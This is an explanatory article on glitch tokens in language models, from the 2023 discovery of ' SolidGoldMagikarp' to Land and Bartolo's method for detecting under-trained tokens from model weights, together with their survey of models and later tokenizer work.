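# Sander Land and glitch tokens: from SolidGoldMagikarp to model reliability

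## The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp in 2023

Glitch tokens are entries in a language model's vocabulary that reliably make the model malfunction. When a user asks the model to repeat one, it may print an unrelated word, reply that it cannot hear, or stop mid-sentence, although it copies ordinary words and even random letters correctly. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made glitch tokens widely known in February 2023 with the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front. In 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo published a way to find such tokens from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Glitch tokens usually arise when a string is added to the vocabulary but hardly ever appears as a token during training.

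### How text becomes tokens

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single bytes, and replaces each one with its ID number in a fixed vocabulary. Yedidia (2023), in *SmartyHeaderCode*, gives the example of "Hello world!", which the GPT-2 tokenizer turns into the IDs 15496, 995 and 0, for "Hello", " world" and "!". GPT-2 and GPT-3 share one vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

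The model uses the ID to look up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In the smallest GPT-2 the list has 768 numbers, so one can picture each token as a point in 768-dimensional space. Training moves the points, and tokens with related meanings tend to end up near each other. The model also uses embeddings to predict the next token. It computes a vector *h* and scores every token *i* by the dot product *h·e<sub>i</sub>*, where *e<sub>i</sub>* is that token's output embedding. The token with the highest score is the most probable. GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, a design called tied embeddings. GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary plus some padding, has two separate tables. In both designs, the model can learn how to process a token as input only from texts that contain it.

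Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the usual way to build the vocabulary. It starts from the 256 possible bytes. A program counts adjacent pairs of tokens in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. GPT-2's vocabulary took 50,000 merges, and the token IDs follow the order of the merges.

The username TheNitromeFan shows how BPE merges can leave a rarely used token in the vocabulary. By the time the vocabulary had about 42,000 entries, earlier merges had produced " The", "Fan" and "Nitrome" (ID 42066, also the name of a game studio), so each mention of the user consisted of three tokens. " The" and "Nitrome" then became the most frequent pair and were merged into " TheNitrome" (ID 42089). Almost nobody writes " TheNitrome" without "Fan" after it, so the pair " TheNitrome" and "Fan" was about as frequent as the previous one,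 and the next merge produced " TheNitromeFan" (ID 42090). The tokenizer then turned the whole username into a single token. BPE never deletes an entry, so " TheNitrome" stayed in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer now produces it only where something other than "Fan" follows. Mentions of this user therefore give a model no training on " TheNitrome".

### Odd strings near the centre

Rumbelow and Watkins found broken tokens by accident while working at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They were developing a method for seeing what a language model has learned. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes how the method searches embedding space step by step for the prompt most likely to produce a chosen completion. This only works if neighbouring embeddings have related meanings, so the pair sorted the embeddings into groups with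 k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

Most groups made sense. But when they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each group, expecting a typical member, they kept getting the same few strings: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint", and some control characters. Usually the string did not belong to the group whose centre it was nearest to.

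They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest norm, meaning they lay closest to the origin of the space. Many of them lay unusually close to the centroid, the average position of all 50,257 tokens. In GPT-J, the average token is 1.003 away from the centroid, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 away. A commenter on the second post identified a known effect called hubness, in which a point in the middle of a high-dimensional cloud is a near neighbour of almost everything. This would explain why the same strings turned up for group after group.

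In their second post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported that this pattern did not hold in GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, where the odd tokens tend to lie as *far* as possible from the centroid. They also asked three open models to copy anomalous tokens, after showing them three examples of a string followed by its copy. The table shows how many strings each model repeated.

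| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

The nonsense strings are an important control because they show that the models can copy meaningless text made of tokens they know. GPT2-xl also did much better on the anomalous tokens than GPT-J, a far bigger model. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that being close to the centroid makes tokens harder to repeat. They also suggested that tokens that were hardly trained may stay at their initial positions, which may differ between models.

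### Asking for every token in turn

The open models' failures were fairly bland. GPT-3 and ChatGPT produced stranger ones, but OpenAI had not released their embeddings, so the only way to find their glitch tokens was to prompt them. Rumbelow and Watkins put each of the 50,257 tokens into a "Please repeat" prompt for GPT-3's davinci-instruct-beta, a version tuned to follow instructions. Automatic matching, which ignored capitals and quotation marks, ruled out all but a few thousand. They then gave the remaining tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list, which narrowed the set to 374.

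They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly word endings that rarely appear alone. ChatGPT returned "ysics" as "physics" and "ignty" as "sovereignty", but would print the bare ending with further prompting. The authors admitted that the division was a matter of judgement, and they soon expanded the weird list to 141.

ChatGPT returned " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and it stalled on most of the other weird tokens. Davinci-instruct-beta gave more varied replies. Some were evasive ("I can't hear you"). It spelled out "SpaceEngineers" as "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" and answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." An ordinary token, " newcom", appeared in roughly 15% of its many thousands of replies, and nobody could explain why.

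Some answers also changed from one run to the next at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 it always picks the highest-scoring one, so the same prompt should give the same reply. For " guiActiveUn", the replies "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" came up about equally often. The authors guessed that several continuations had nearly equal scores, so rounding errors determined which one the model chose.

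Some Twitter users knew of the " SolidGoldMagikarp" oddity three days before the first post. In a thread of 2 February 2023, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, one participant named it as a favourite. Another noted that ChatGPT very reliably produced "distribute" where the older text-davinci-002 produced "disperse", and used such answers to tell models apart. Rumbelow and Watkins added a search of the whole vocabulary and a list that others could test.

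They also had good evidence that the token, not the string itself, causes the failure. They told Vice for *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023) that the model repeated the string correctly if they changed one letter or its capitalization. The tokenizer splits a changed string into different, more familiar tokens.

The eerier replies are easy to overinterpret. Under the second post, a commenter gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language, and asked for a sentence in which the language's inventor describes itself. GPT-3 wrote about a powerful being spreading its code across the universe. Another reader suggested a control, so the commenter ran the same prompt without the glitch tokens. GPT-3 still wrote about a sentient being striving to reach its highest potential, which suggested that the drama had come largely from the prompt.

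Geometry partly explains why the model fails to print these tokens. Suppose the output embedding of token *k* lies in the interior of the cloud, so that it is a weighted average of other embeddings, *e<sub>k</sub>* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>e<sub>i</sub>*, with positive weights that add up to 1. Its score *h·e<sub>k</sub>* is then the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest of its values. Whatever *h* the model computes, some other token scores at least as high, and at temperature 0 the model prints that one. The LessWrong post *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) tested this idea and found 510 tokens that never had the highest score, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 others of the 133 weird tokens. In a control with 50,257 random embeddings, each one had the highest score at least 16 times. This does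 not explain the remaining 48 weird tokens, or why training put the embeddings in the interior.

### Where the strings came from

Several of the names belong to members of the Reddit forum r/counting, who count upward by whole numbers, one post at a time. After almost ten years, they had nearly reached five million. Watkins told Vice that six of the tokens were usernames from the top ten of the forum's hall of fame, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " davidjl". "TPPStreamerBot" was a bot that posted live updates about Twitch Plays Pokémon, a game that a crowd of viewers controlled through a chat window.

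Other strings come from text that people seldom read. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShipAvailable" and "inventoryQuantity" are fields from the back end of an online shop. Many more come from game logs and files. " attRot" is a variable in Kerbal Space Program, "ForgeModLoader" belongs to Minecraft, and " Leilan" and " Mechdragon" are characters in the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Nobody found a source for "?????-?????-".

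Rumbelow and Watkins drew a "possible, partial explanation" from this. They supposed that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw scraped web text, then trained the models on a more carefully selected collection that left out much of the shop code, logs and Reddit threads. The tokens would have stayed in the vocabulary, but the models would have had little or nothing from which to learn them. Rumbelow and Watkins admitted they had no good argument for why this should put the tokens near the centroid, and Rumbelow told Vice that it "doesn't really fully explain the extent of the weirdness".

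The guess has two parts, and the evidence supports one better than the other. The first part is that these tokens rarely appeared in the model's training text. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, but volunteers recreated it as a public collection, OpenWebText. For *Glitch Token Catalog* (2024), a LessWrong author who writes as Lao Mein counted how many of OpenWebText's 20,610 files contain each token. The rarest tokens overlapped heavily with the 2023 list, as the guess predicts.

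The second part, that selection removed the source text, looks weaker. Searches of OpenWebText found contexts for many of the tokens. The fragment " practition" occurs there 13 times, mostly in misspellings such as "practitioneer", while longer tokens absorb the correctly spelled "practitioner". BPE alone made that token rare, without any filtering, as it did with " TheNitrome". Other tokens may be common but confined to a single source. One consists of 64 characters of garbled text, and all 9,468 of its occurrences in OpenWebText come from archive.org, so a model would see it often but in only one kind of context. The sign "ⓘ" seems to be a similar case. According to *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, another LessWrong post, GPT-2 associates it very strongly with geology archives, and when the sign was inserted into a sentence about Paris, the model began writing about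 mines. The token must have appeared in training for the model to form such a strong association.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 does not mention a separate body of text for the tokenizer either. But OpenWebText is a reconstruction, and GPT-3 was trained on much more text than GPT-2, so these searches cannot settle what was in either model's training data. A full username like " SolidGoldMagikarp" is also not a fragment of a longer string, so a difference between the tokenizer's text and the model's training text remains a natural explanation for such tokens. A later reviewer of the first post considered it understood that the model mapped these tokens to more or less random features because they were rare or absent in training. That seems right but incomplete, since it would not have allowed anyone to predict the response "distribute".

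### The patch, and " davidjl" in GPT-4

On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their first post saying that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. They inferred this because it had begun overnight to repeat the strings. OpenAI's older GPT-3 models, which developers could still access directly, continued to fail. Watkins had told Vice beforehand that a patch would not fix the underlying problem, and he was soon proved right.

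GPT-4 and the newer versions of GPT-3.5 came with a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Its tokenizer splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into five common tokens, " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", so the old failure disappears. But in April 2023 Yedidia went through the last 2,000 IDs in the new vocabulary and found three tokens that the models could not repeat: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". The last of these, a shortened form of the r/counting username davidjl123, had also been on the 2023 list for GPT-3.

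The case reached a wider audience in June through the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, collected replies in which GPT-4 read the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", and noted that davidjl123 had made 163,477 posts on the counting forum. The token ID he gives, 23282, is from GPT-2's vocabulary. In GPT-4's vocabulary, the ID of " davidjl" is between 98,000 and 99,999, so the token was not carried over from GPT-2.

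Fell (2023), in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "Unspeakable" Glitch Tokens*, tested IDs 70,000 to 97,999 by hand, pasting about 200 tokens at a time into ChatGPT and comparing the output with the input. Fell found 38 tokens that ChatGPT had difficulty repeating and 11 more that it almost always mistook for a different word. One of the 38, " guiActive", had also been on the list for GPT-3. Fell was puzzled that three of the strangest tokens had consecutive IDs: " ForCanBeConverted", " ForCanBeConvertedToF" and " ForCanBeConvertedToForeach". They seem to have formed the same way as " TheNitrome", with each merge directly following the last and leaving a fragment behind.

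Fell had to search by hand because the clustering that exposed the first glitch tokens needs a model's embeddings, and OpenAI kept those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 private. Even for GPT-3, Rumbelow and Watkins had relied on the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which share its vocabulary. Prompting needs no embeddings, but it is slow, and Yedidia's prompting script flagged many tokens that the model had mishandled for uninteresting reasons. The problem was not limited to OpenAI, as Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, pointed to similar failures in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even when a developer published the weights, a token's distance from the centroid was not a reliable guide, because the pattern in GPT-J was reversed in GPT2-xl. Land and Bartolo's indicators were meant to provide what nobody had in 2023, a measure that could identify the neglected tokens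 in any open model, regardless of its design.

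## How Land and Bartolo detected under-trained tokens in 2024

Sander Land was a machine learning engineer at Cohere, a company that builds language models, when he and Max Bartolo published their method. He worked on model evaluation, post-training (turning a raw text predictor into an assistant) and reward modelling (training a second model to score answers). In his 2024 talk for the PyData Amsterdam conference, *Terrible tokenizer troubles in large language models*, he called the tokenizer an "important but often neglected component" and promised the audience a "zoo of bugs".

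Land and Bartolo described their method in *Fishing for Magikarp*, which they posted in May 2024 and presented that November in Miami at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. They looked for under-trained tokens, meaning tokens that appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. This term refers to a cause, while "glitch token" refers to behaviour, and the method examines the two separately. Land and Bartolo first analyse the tokenizer and remove the entries they cannot test. They then compute an indicator, a number that ranks the remaining tokens by how under-trained they are likely to be. Finally, they verify the most suspicious tokens by prompting the model to repeat them, which is the only step that requires running the model.

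### Entries that no prompt can test

Land and Bartolo find the tokens that cannot appear in a prompt by decoding each token ID into text, re-encoding the text, and checking whether the result is the same ID.

The round trip fails for partial UTF-8 tokens. UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, uses one byte for an English letter but two to four for most other characters, such as two for "é". A vocabulary that starts from single bytes therefore contains tokens that hold only part of a character, and these can't be written on their own as text in a prompt.

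Other entries decode into valid text, but the tokenizer encodes that text as different tokens. For example, if a tokenizer splits every number into single digits before applying merges, a "2023" entry in its vocabulary is unreachable because no text will produce it. Land and Bartolo set aside both the partial UTF-8 tokens and the unreachable ones.

This sorting changed the results of a later survey. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched the embedding tables in 291 public model repositories for near-zero input embeddings, meaning those with a norm (length) below one millionth. They found some in 92 repositories. After they applied Land and Bartolo's round-trip test and also tried each string inside eight phrase templates, 67 repositories still had such a token. In the other 25, every near-zero embedding belonged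 to padding or to an entry that the tokenizer did not produce.

But a token can pass the round-trip test even if the model has barely been trained on it. " TheNitrome" passes because the tokenizer produces it when given that string alone. To find out whether a model had learned such a token, Land and Bartolo examined the model's weights.

### Weight decay shrinks the embeddings of unseen tokens

Many models, like GPT-J, have untied embeddings, meaning separate input and output tables. The gradient for a row in the input table is the correction computed from the model's errors. If a token never appears in the training text, the gradient for its row is exactly zero at every step.

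The row still changes if the developer uses weight decay, a rule that shrinks weights slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the usual form: each parameter is multiplied by 1 − 0.1·*η*, where *η* is the learning rate, the size of the training steps. With a general decay strength *λ* in place of 0.1, an input embedding that receives no other updates has this norm after *T* steps:

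‖*e*(*T*)‖ = ‖*e*(0)‖ · (1 − *η*<sub>1</sub>*λ*)(1 − *η*<sub>2</sub>*λ*) … (1 − *η<sub>T</sub>λ*)

With a learning rate of 0.0004 and *λ* = 0.1, each factor is 0.99996. That looks harmless, but it halves the norm about every 17,000 steps, and large training runs can last a million. Tokens that do occur receive updates that counteract the shrinkage. For untied models, Land and Bartolo therefore use the norm of the input embedding as the indicator. If *E<sub>i</sub>* is the row for token *i*, with *d* numbers in it, then

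indicator(*i*) = ‖*E<sub>i</sub>*‖ = √(*E<sub>i1</sub>*² + *E<sub>i2</sub>*² + … + *E<sub>id</sub>*²)

and the smallest values are the most suspicious. Rumbelow and Watkins's mistaken first guess, that their odd tokens had the smallest norms, thus has a sound basis in an untied model with weight decay.

Liu and colleagues tested the shrinkage equation on OLMoE, another model from the Allen Institute with public training data. OLMoE has 251 input embeddings with near-zero norms. None of those tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, while every token that did occur had a norm between 0.11 and 0.60. Of the 251 norms, 250 lay between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, about what the equation predicts for a row that received no gradient during the whole run. The sample covers a tiny part of the 5.13 trillion tokens in the training schedule, so the zero counts alone would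 prove little. The tight cluster is much stronger evidence, because even one ordinary update late in training would have moved a row out of it.

The indicator depends on how the developer applies weight decay, and Land and Bartolo discuss two model families, OLMo v1 and Pythia, where this affects the results. OLMo 2 is a later example. Its developers switched off weight decay for embeddings because they had found that it made embeddings too small, which can produce large gradients in the early layers and make training less stable. Without decay, the row of an unseen token keeps its starting values. OLMo 2 draws each starting weight from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the 7-billion-parameter model, each row has 4,096 numbers, so an untouched row has a norm of about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28, and a search for norms near zero would miss it.

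### Tied embeddings share a direction

The norm also fails to identify under-trained tokens in models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2. Liu and colleagues found reachable tokens with near-zero input embeddings in 67 of 190 untied repositories and in none of the 101 tied ones. Tied models can still have under-trained tokens, but the embeddings of these tokens keep a normal length because training on prediction changes every row of the shared table at every step, including the rows of tokens that never occur.

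These changes follow a pattern. To predict the next token, the model converts the scores *h·e<sub>i</sub>* into probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* that add up to 1. Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next and lowers all the others. With plain gradient descent, the update for each token *i* that does not come next is

*e<sub>i</sub>* ← *e<sub>i</sub>* − *η p<sub>i</sub> h*

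while the correct token *c* moves the opposite way:

*e<sub>c</sub>* ← *e<sub>c</sub>* + *η*(1 − *p<sub>c</sub>*) *h*

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) pointed out in *Too Much in Common* that each training step pushes all the embeddings except the correct token's in the same direction. A token that occurs in the text is sometimes the correct one, and the pushes it receives then give its embedding a direction of its own. An unseen token is never correct, so its embedding only moves away from *h*. The vector *h* varies with the context, but the part common to all contexts adds up over training. The embeddings of unseen tokens therefore drift in a shared direction, which gives these tokens low scores in almost any context.

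Land and Bartolo find this direction from tokens that they already know to be unused. Many vocabularies have some, such as placeholders that the developer reserved for later or padding rows beyond the end of the real vocabulary. Let *R* be a set of such reference tokens and *U<sub>i</sub>* the embedding of token *i* in the table used for prediction. The average of the reference embeddings is

*u* = (1/|*R*|) Σ<sub>*r* in *R*</sub> *U<sub>r</sub>*

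and the indicator is the cosine distance from this average:

indicator(*i*) = 1 − (*U<sub>i</sub>* · *u*) / (‖*U<sub>i</sub>*‖ ‖*u*‖)

The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Low values again suggest that a token is under-trained.

As a made-up example, suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the two known unused tokens have the rows (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), which average to (1, 0). A token with the row (2, 0.1) points in almost the same direction as this average, at a cosine distance of 0.001, so it looks under-trained. A token with the row (0.5, 2) is at a distance of 0.76 and looks normal. These last two tokens have norms of 2.00 and 2.06, so they would be hard to tell apart by length.

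Cosine distance ignores length, which is useful because unseen tokens can move different distances in the shared direction. The reference point also avoids the problem with the 2023 centroid, which gave opposite results in different models.

This method requires someone to choose the reference tokens, and a bad choice can ruin the ranking. If the reference set in the example also included a third token, with the row (0, 3), that the model had used often in training, the average would become (0.67, 1). The under-trained token would then be at a distance of 0.40 and the normal one at 0.06, reversing their order. A single mistake would matter much less among dozens of sound reference tokens, but some vocabularies have few candidates.

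Outsiders who examine a finished model can use only the unused entries it already contains, but developers who train their own models can avoid this problem by adding unused tokens in advance. *MUTANT* (2025), which describes a multilingual tokenizer, took this approach with a small tied model. Its developers added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data, averaged their embeddings, and searched for the nearest neighbours of that average by cosine distance.

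### Prompting the model to repeat the candidates

A suspicious embedding suggests that a token appeared too rarely in training, but the model may still have learned enough to use it. Land and Bartolo therefore take the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious indicator values and test each one with three prompts designed to make the model repeat it. They count a token as confirmed as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% at the point where the repetition should come on all three prompts.

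Reading the probability directly avoids some of the noise in the 2023 searches, which relied on printed replies and so could be affected by chatty introductions, changed capitals and random sampling. A model may also respond badly to one particular wording, so the test uses three prompts, and success on any one of them is enough to clear the token.

The 1% threshold is strict. If a model gave a token a probability of 3% on one prompt and almost nothing on the other two, Land and Bartolo would not count it, although a user who asked the model to repeat the token would nearly always get something else. Their totals therefore leave out many tokens that models handle badly but can occasionally repeat.

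The 2% cut-off also limits the totals, because the method can never confirm more than that share of the vocabulary, however many tokens the model has failed to learn.

### The check against OLMo's training data

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot count how often a token appeared in it. The data for OLMo v1.7, an earlier model in the OLMo family, is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare their indicators with the number of times each token occurs there. They found that the two were correlated over ten orders of magnitude. This is direct evidence that the indicators measure what they should, which nobody had been able to show for distance from the centroid.

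They also used OLMo v1.7 to find out how many under-trained tokens the 2% cut-off misses. For this one model, they ran the repetition prompts on all 49,575 tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. The 993 tokens in the top 2% included 175 of these, or 92%.

| OLMo v1.7 tokens | Tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% by indicator | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| All other tokens | 48,582 | 16 | 0.03% |
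| Whole vocabulary | 49,575 | 191 | 0.39% |

A token in the top 2% was about 46 times as likely to fail the test as a token picked at random from the vocabulary. With three prompts per token, checking the whole vocabulary takes almost 149,000 prompts, while checking only the top 2% takes fewer than 3,000. *Fishing for Magikarp* lists 178 confirmed tokens for this model in its main table instead of 175, which would only raise the share found from 92% to 93%.

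Verification was necessary because a list based on the weights alone would have consisted mostly of tokens that do not meet Land and Bartolo's standard for failure. The model gave 818 of the 993 candidates a probability of at least 1% on at least one prompt. It probably saw some of these tokens rarely, but often enough to copy them.

The 16 tokens outside the top 2% are harder to interpret. Some may have fallen just below the cut-off, and others may fail for reasons that have little to do with how often the model saw them. An indicator that tracks frequency could easily rank a token as normal if it is common but appears in only one kind of context, like the garbled one from archive.org.

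The 92% also comes from a single model. If a model's training data is secret, researchers can still run the prompts on the whole vocabulary to see what the cut-off missed, but they cannot check the indicator against real token counts. All the models Land and Bartolo tested use BPE vocabularies. The indicators should also work for other kinds of tokenizer, because the reasoning about gradients and weight decay does not depend on how the vocabulary was built, but the paper does not test this.

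### The magikarp tool and its reports

Land and Bartolo released their code in an open repository built around a Python package called magikarp. To examine a new model, a user runs one script that ranks the vocabulary and verifies the candidates, then a second that turns the results into plots and a written report.

An untied model needs little preparation because its indicator requires no reference tokens. For a tied model, the user has to enter the IDs of some unused tokens by hand. If the repository already covers a related model, copying its IDs will probably work. For an entirely new family, the instructions recommend starting with a guess, such as token ID 0. The user starts the script, stops it when it begins to prompt the model, and searches the vocabulary file it has written for tokens that are more likely to be unused. The user then reruns the script with those tokens as the reference.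 This procedure is crude and relies on the user's judgement for the most delicate choice in the method.

The repository also contains reports on individual models that are more detailed than the paper. They mark entries that failed the round trip with a special pair of question marks, so that readers can distinguish tokens the model never learned from those the tokenizer never produces. Others can contribute reports on more models if they supply the reference tokens and result files. People without the hardware to run a model can suggest it instead, although the maintainers warn that larger models are less likely to get priority.

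## Where under-trained tokens come from, and Land's later tokenizer designs

Land and Bartolo applied their method to 24 open models and confirmed under-trained tokens in every one. The method tests only 2% of a model's vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* reports that typically 5% to 50% of the tested tokens were confirmed as under-trained, or about 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Some models fall well outside this range. AI21's Jamba had 6 confirmed tokens in a vocabulary of 65,536, while the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 had 2,450 out of 151,646. The Qwen figure is probably too low, because 83% of the tested tokens were confirmed and the untested ones likely include more.

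### Models that share a tokenizer

If under-trained tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, the same vocabulary should have more of them in a model trained on different text. The survey's data can be used to test this because several developers had reused someone else's tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Model | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
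| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 993 | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 993 | 178 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 |

The research group EleutherAI built the GPT-NeoX tokenizer from the Pile, a public text collection, and trained GPT-NeoX and Pythia on it. The Allen Institute used the same tokenizer for OLMo but trained the model on other data. OLMo has about 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX. This strongly supports the mismatch explanation, since all three models have untied embeddings and went through the same test.

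Results for the GPT-2 group suggest the same thing, but the comparison is less clean because GPT-2's tied embeddings required the cosine-distance indicator. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in Microsoft's Phi-2 and in GPT-J, but not in GPT-2. GPT-2's training data may therefore have included the username often enough for the model to copy it at least occasionally, which would count against the 2023 guess that OpenAI had filtered out the forum text.

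Models from the same family can differ widely in their number of under-trained tokens, and mismatch alone does not explain why. Google's Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens and Gemma 7B had 800, out of 5,117 tested in each. Cohere's Command R had 306, while the larger Command R+ had 75. The choice of indicator does not explain the Gemma difference, because three alternatives gave 2,889 to 3,310 for Gemma 2B and 797 to 802 for Gemma 7B.

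Land and Bartolo do not offer a cause. Larger models may be better at copying rare tokens, which would lower the count even if those tokens were equally rare in the smaller models' training data. But Llama 2 had more confirmed tokens in its 70-billion-parameter version (32) than in its 7-billion-parameter version (20). The models in a family may also have been trained on different amounts or kinds of text.

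### Fragments, unused bytes and a Wordle list

Some tokens, such as intermediate fragments like " TheNitrome", would be under-trained even if the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same text. Rakuten 7B, a model with an extended Japanese vocabulary, has a token for 稲田大学, the name of Waseda University (早稲田大学) without its first character. The full name has its own token, so the fragment is almost never used.

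Single bytes are another common source. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, but many vocabularies include a token for each of those thirteen. Properly encoded text can't train these tokens, so they are convenient reference tokens for the cosine-distance indicator. StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, lacks a token for one byte that UTF-8 allows, and its tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker.

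Developers also create unusable tokens when they add entries by hand. Command R's vocabulary contains more than 1,400 manually added emojis that the tokenizer never produces, and the indicators showed that all of them were untrained. Land and Bartolo, who found this fault, both worked at Cohere, which developed Command R.

Other tokens appear only in unusual contexts. Before applying merges, a tokenizer cuts the text into word-like pieces, a step called pre-tokenization. GPT-4's tokenizer lets a piece begin with a punctuation mark, which allowed "$PostalCodesNL" to become a token. A space before the dollar sign changes the split, so the token is not used there.

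A single document can create a token, because BPE counts how often a pair occurs and ignores how many documents contain it. Land and Bartolo could show this for StarCoder2 because its developers had published the tokenizer's training data. "Ostschwizertütsch" and other tokens related to Swiss German came from one source file with solutions for a Wordle game, sorted by dialect. Several long tokens came from a document that used run-together "lorem ipsum" text to illustrate the maximum length of Java variable names. Land and Bartolo suggested limiting how much any one document can add to a pair's count.

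### Tests of closed models in 2024

Land and Bartolo could not compute indicators for models whose weights were secret, so they took candidates from published tokenizers and related open models. They put the candidates into a Python list of "passwords" and asked the model to put each one on its own line unchanged. They found that this prompt avoided false positives better than others.

Mistral's "medium" model failed on strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which is consistent with an earlier leak suggesting that Mistral might have derived the model from Llama 2 70B. Mistral's "large" model failed on tokens from the company's smaller models. It also sometimes printed control tokens that later appeared in the published tokenizer of another Mistral model.

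For Anthropic's models, they searched a published Claude 2 tokenizer for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" in "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appeared to have a different tokenizer.

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and several open models in the survey had reused GPT-4's, so a list of candidate under-trained tokens already existed. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. GPT-4o had a new, larger vocabulary with new problem tokens, including " 天天中彩票APP", which seems to come from Chinese lottery advertising. Another appeared to make GPT-4o end its reply.

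### Fixes and advice to developers

The survey led to several repairs. Gemma's vocabulary had special tokens for HTML tags, but the tokenizer split the tags before it could match them. Google's team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported this.

The fault in StableLM2, a model from Stability AI, was potentially more serious. The company had reused OpenAI's GPT-4 vocabulary and added a rule that splits numbers into single digits, which should have made the old multi-digit tokens unreachable. One version of the tokenizer still produced them, so an ordinary number in a prompt could have been split into untrained tokens. Disabling that version solved the problem.

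Land and Bartolo also found odd tokens in Command R that combined the English flag with invisible characters. They traced these to an open-source Wikipedia text extractor that converted images of flags into emojis. They submitted a correction, which the program's maintainers released, but other models may have used text from the faulty version.

Land later traced errors in benchmarks, the question sets used to compare models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) flagged questions on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official answer. Excluding subjective questions, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels, judging by reference labels from GPT-5.4. The sources of error included mechanical labelling rules and mistakes copied from older benchmarks.

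In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo advise developers to process text identically when they train the tokenizer, train the model and run the model. The tokenizer's training text should also be representative of the model's. Once the tokenizer is finished, developers should run the round-trip test on every entry, which requires no model. They should then look for under-trained tokens after a small test training run, before starting the main one.

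Few developers seem to have made this routine. The 2026 position paper *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* still describes under-trained tokens as "seldom identified" and calls for rigorous tokenizer audits.

### SCRIPT-BPE and partial characters

Land's next project dealt with tokens that contain incomplete characters. Because byte-level BPE ignores where characters begin and end, it can join a whole character to the first bytes of the next one. Thai characters take three bytes each, and many begin with the same two. If an early merge attaches those two bytes to the character before them, the third byte is left to join whatever follows. This often leads to another merge across a character boundary, and so on through the text.

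In *BPE Stays on SCRIPT*, Land and Arnett (2025) trained a Thai tokenizer with a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, 42,831 of which mixed whole and partial characters. They counted 874 such tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer.

Before merging, their alternative, SCRIPT-BPE, represents every character by two tokens instead of bytes, whatever its writing system. The first token identifies a block of characters that share a writing system and a general type, such as Latin letters, and the second gives the character's position in that block. Each position needs its own token, so Land and Arnett divided large blocks into pieces no bigger than the block of 1,448 Latin letters. This leaves 468 block tokens and 1,448 position tokens.

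They also restricted merges so that a block token can merge only with the position token that completes its character, and after that only whole characters can merge with each other. A similar rule works for bytes. The table gives averages for tokenizers they trained separately on 12 languages, with and without the restriction.

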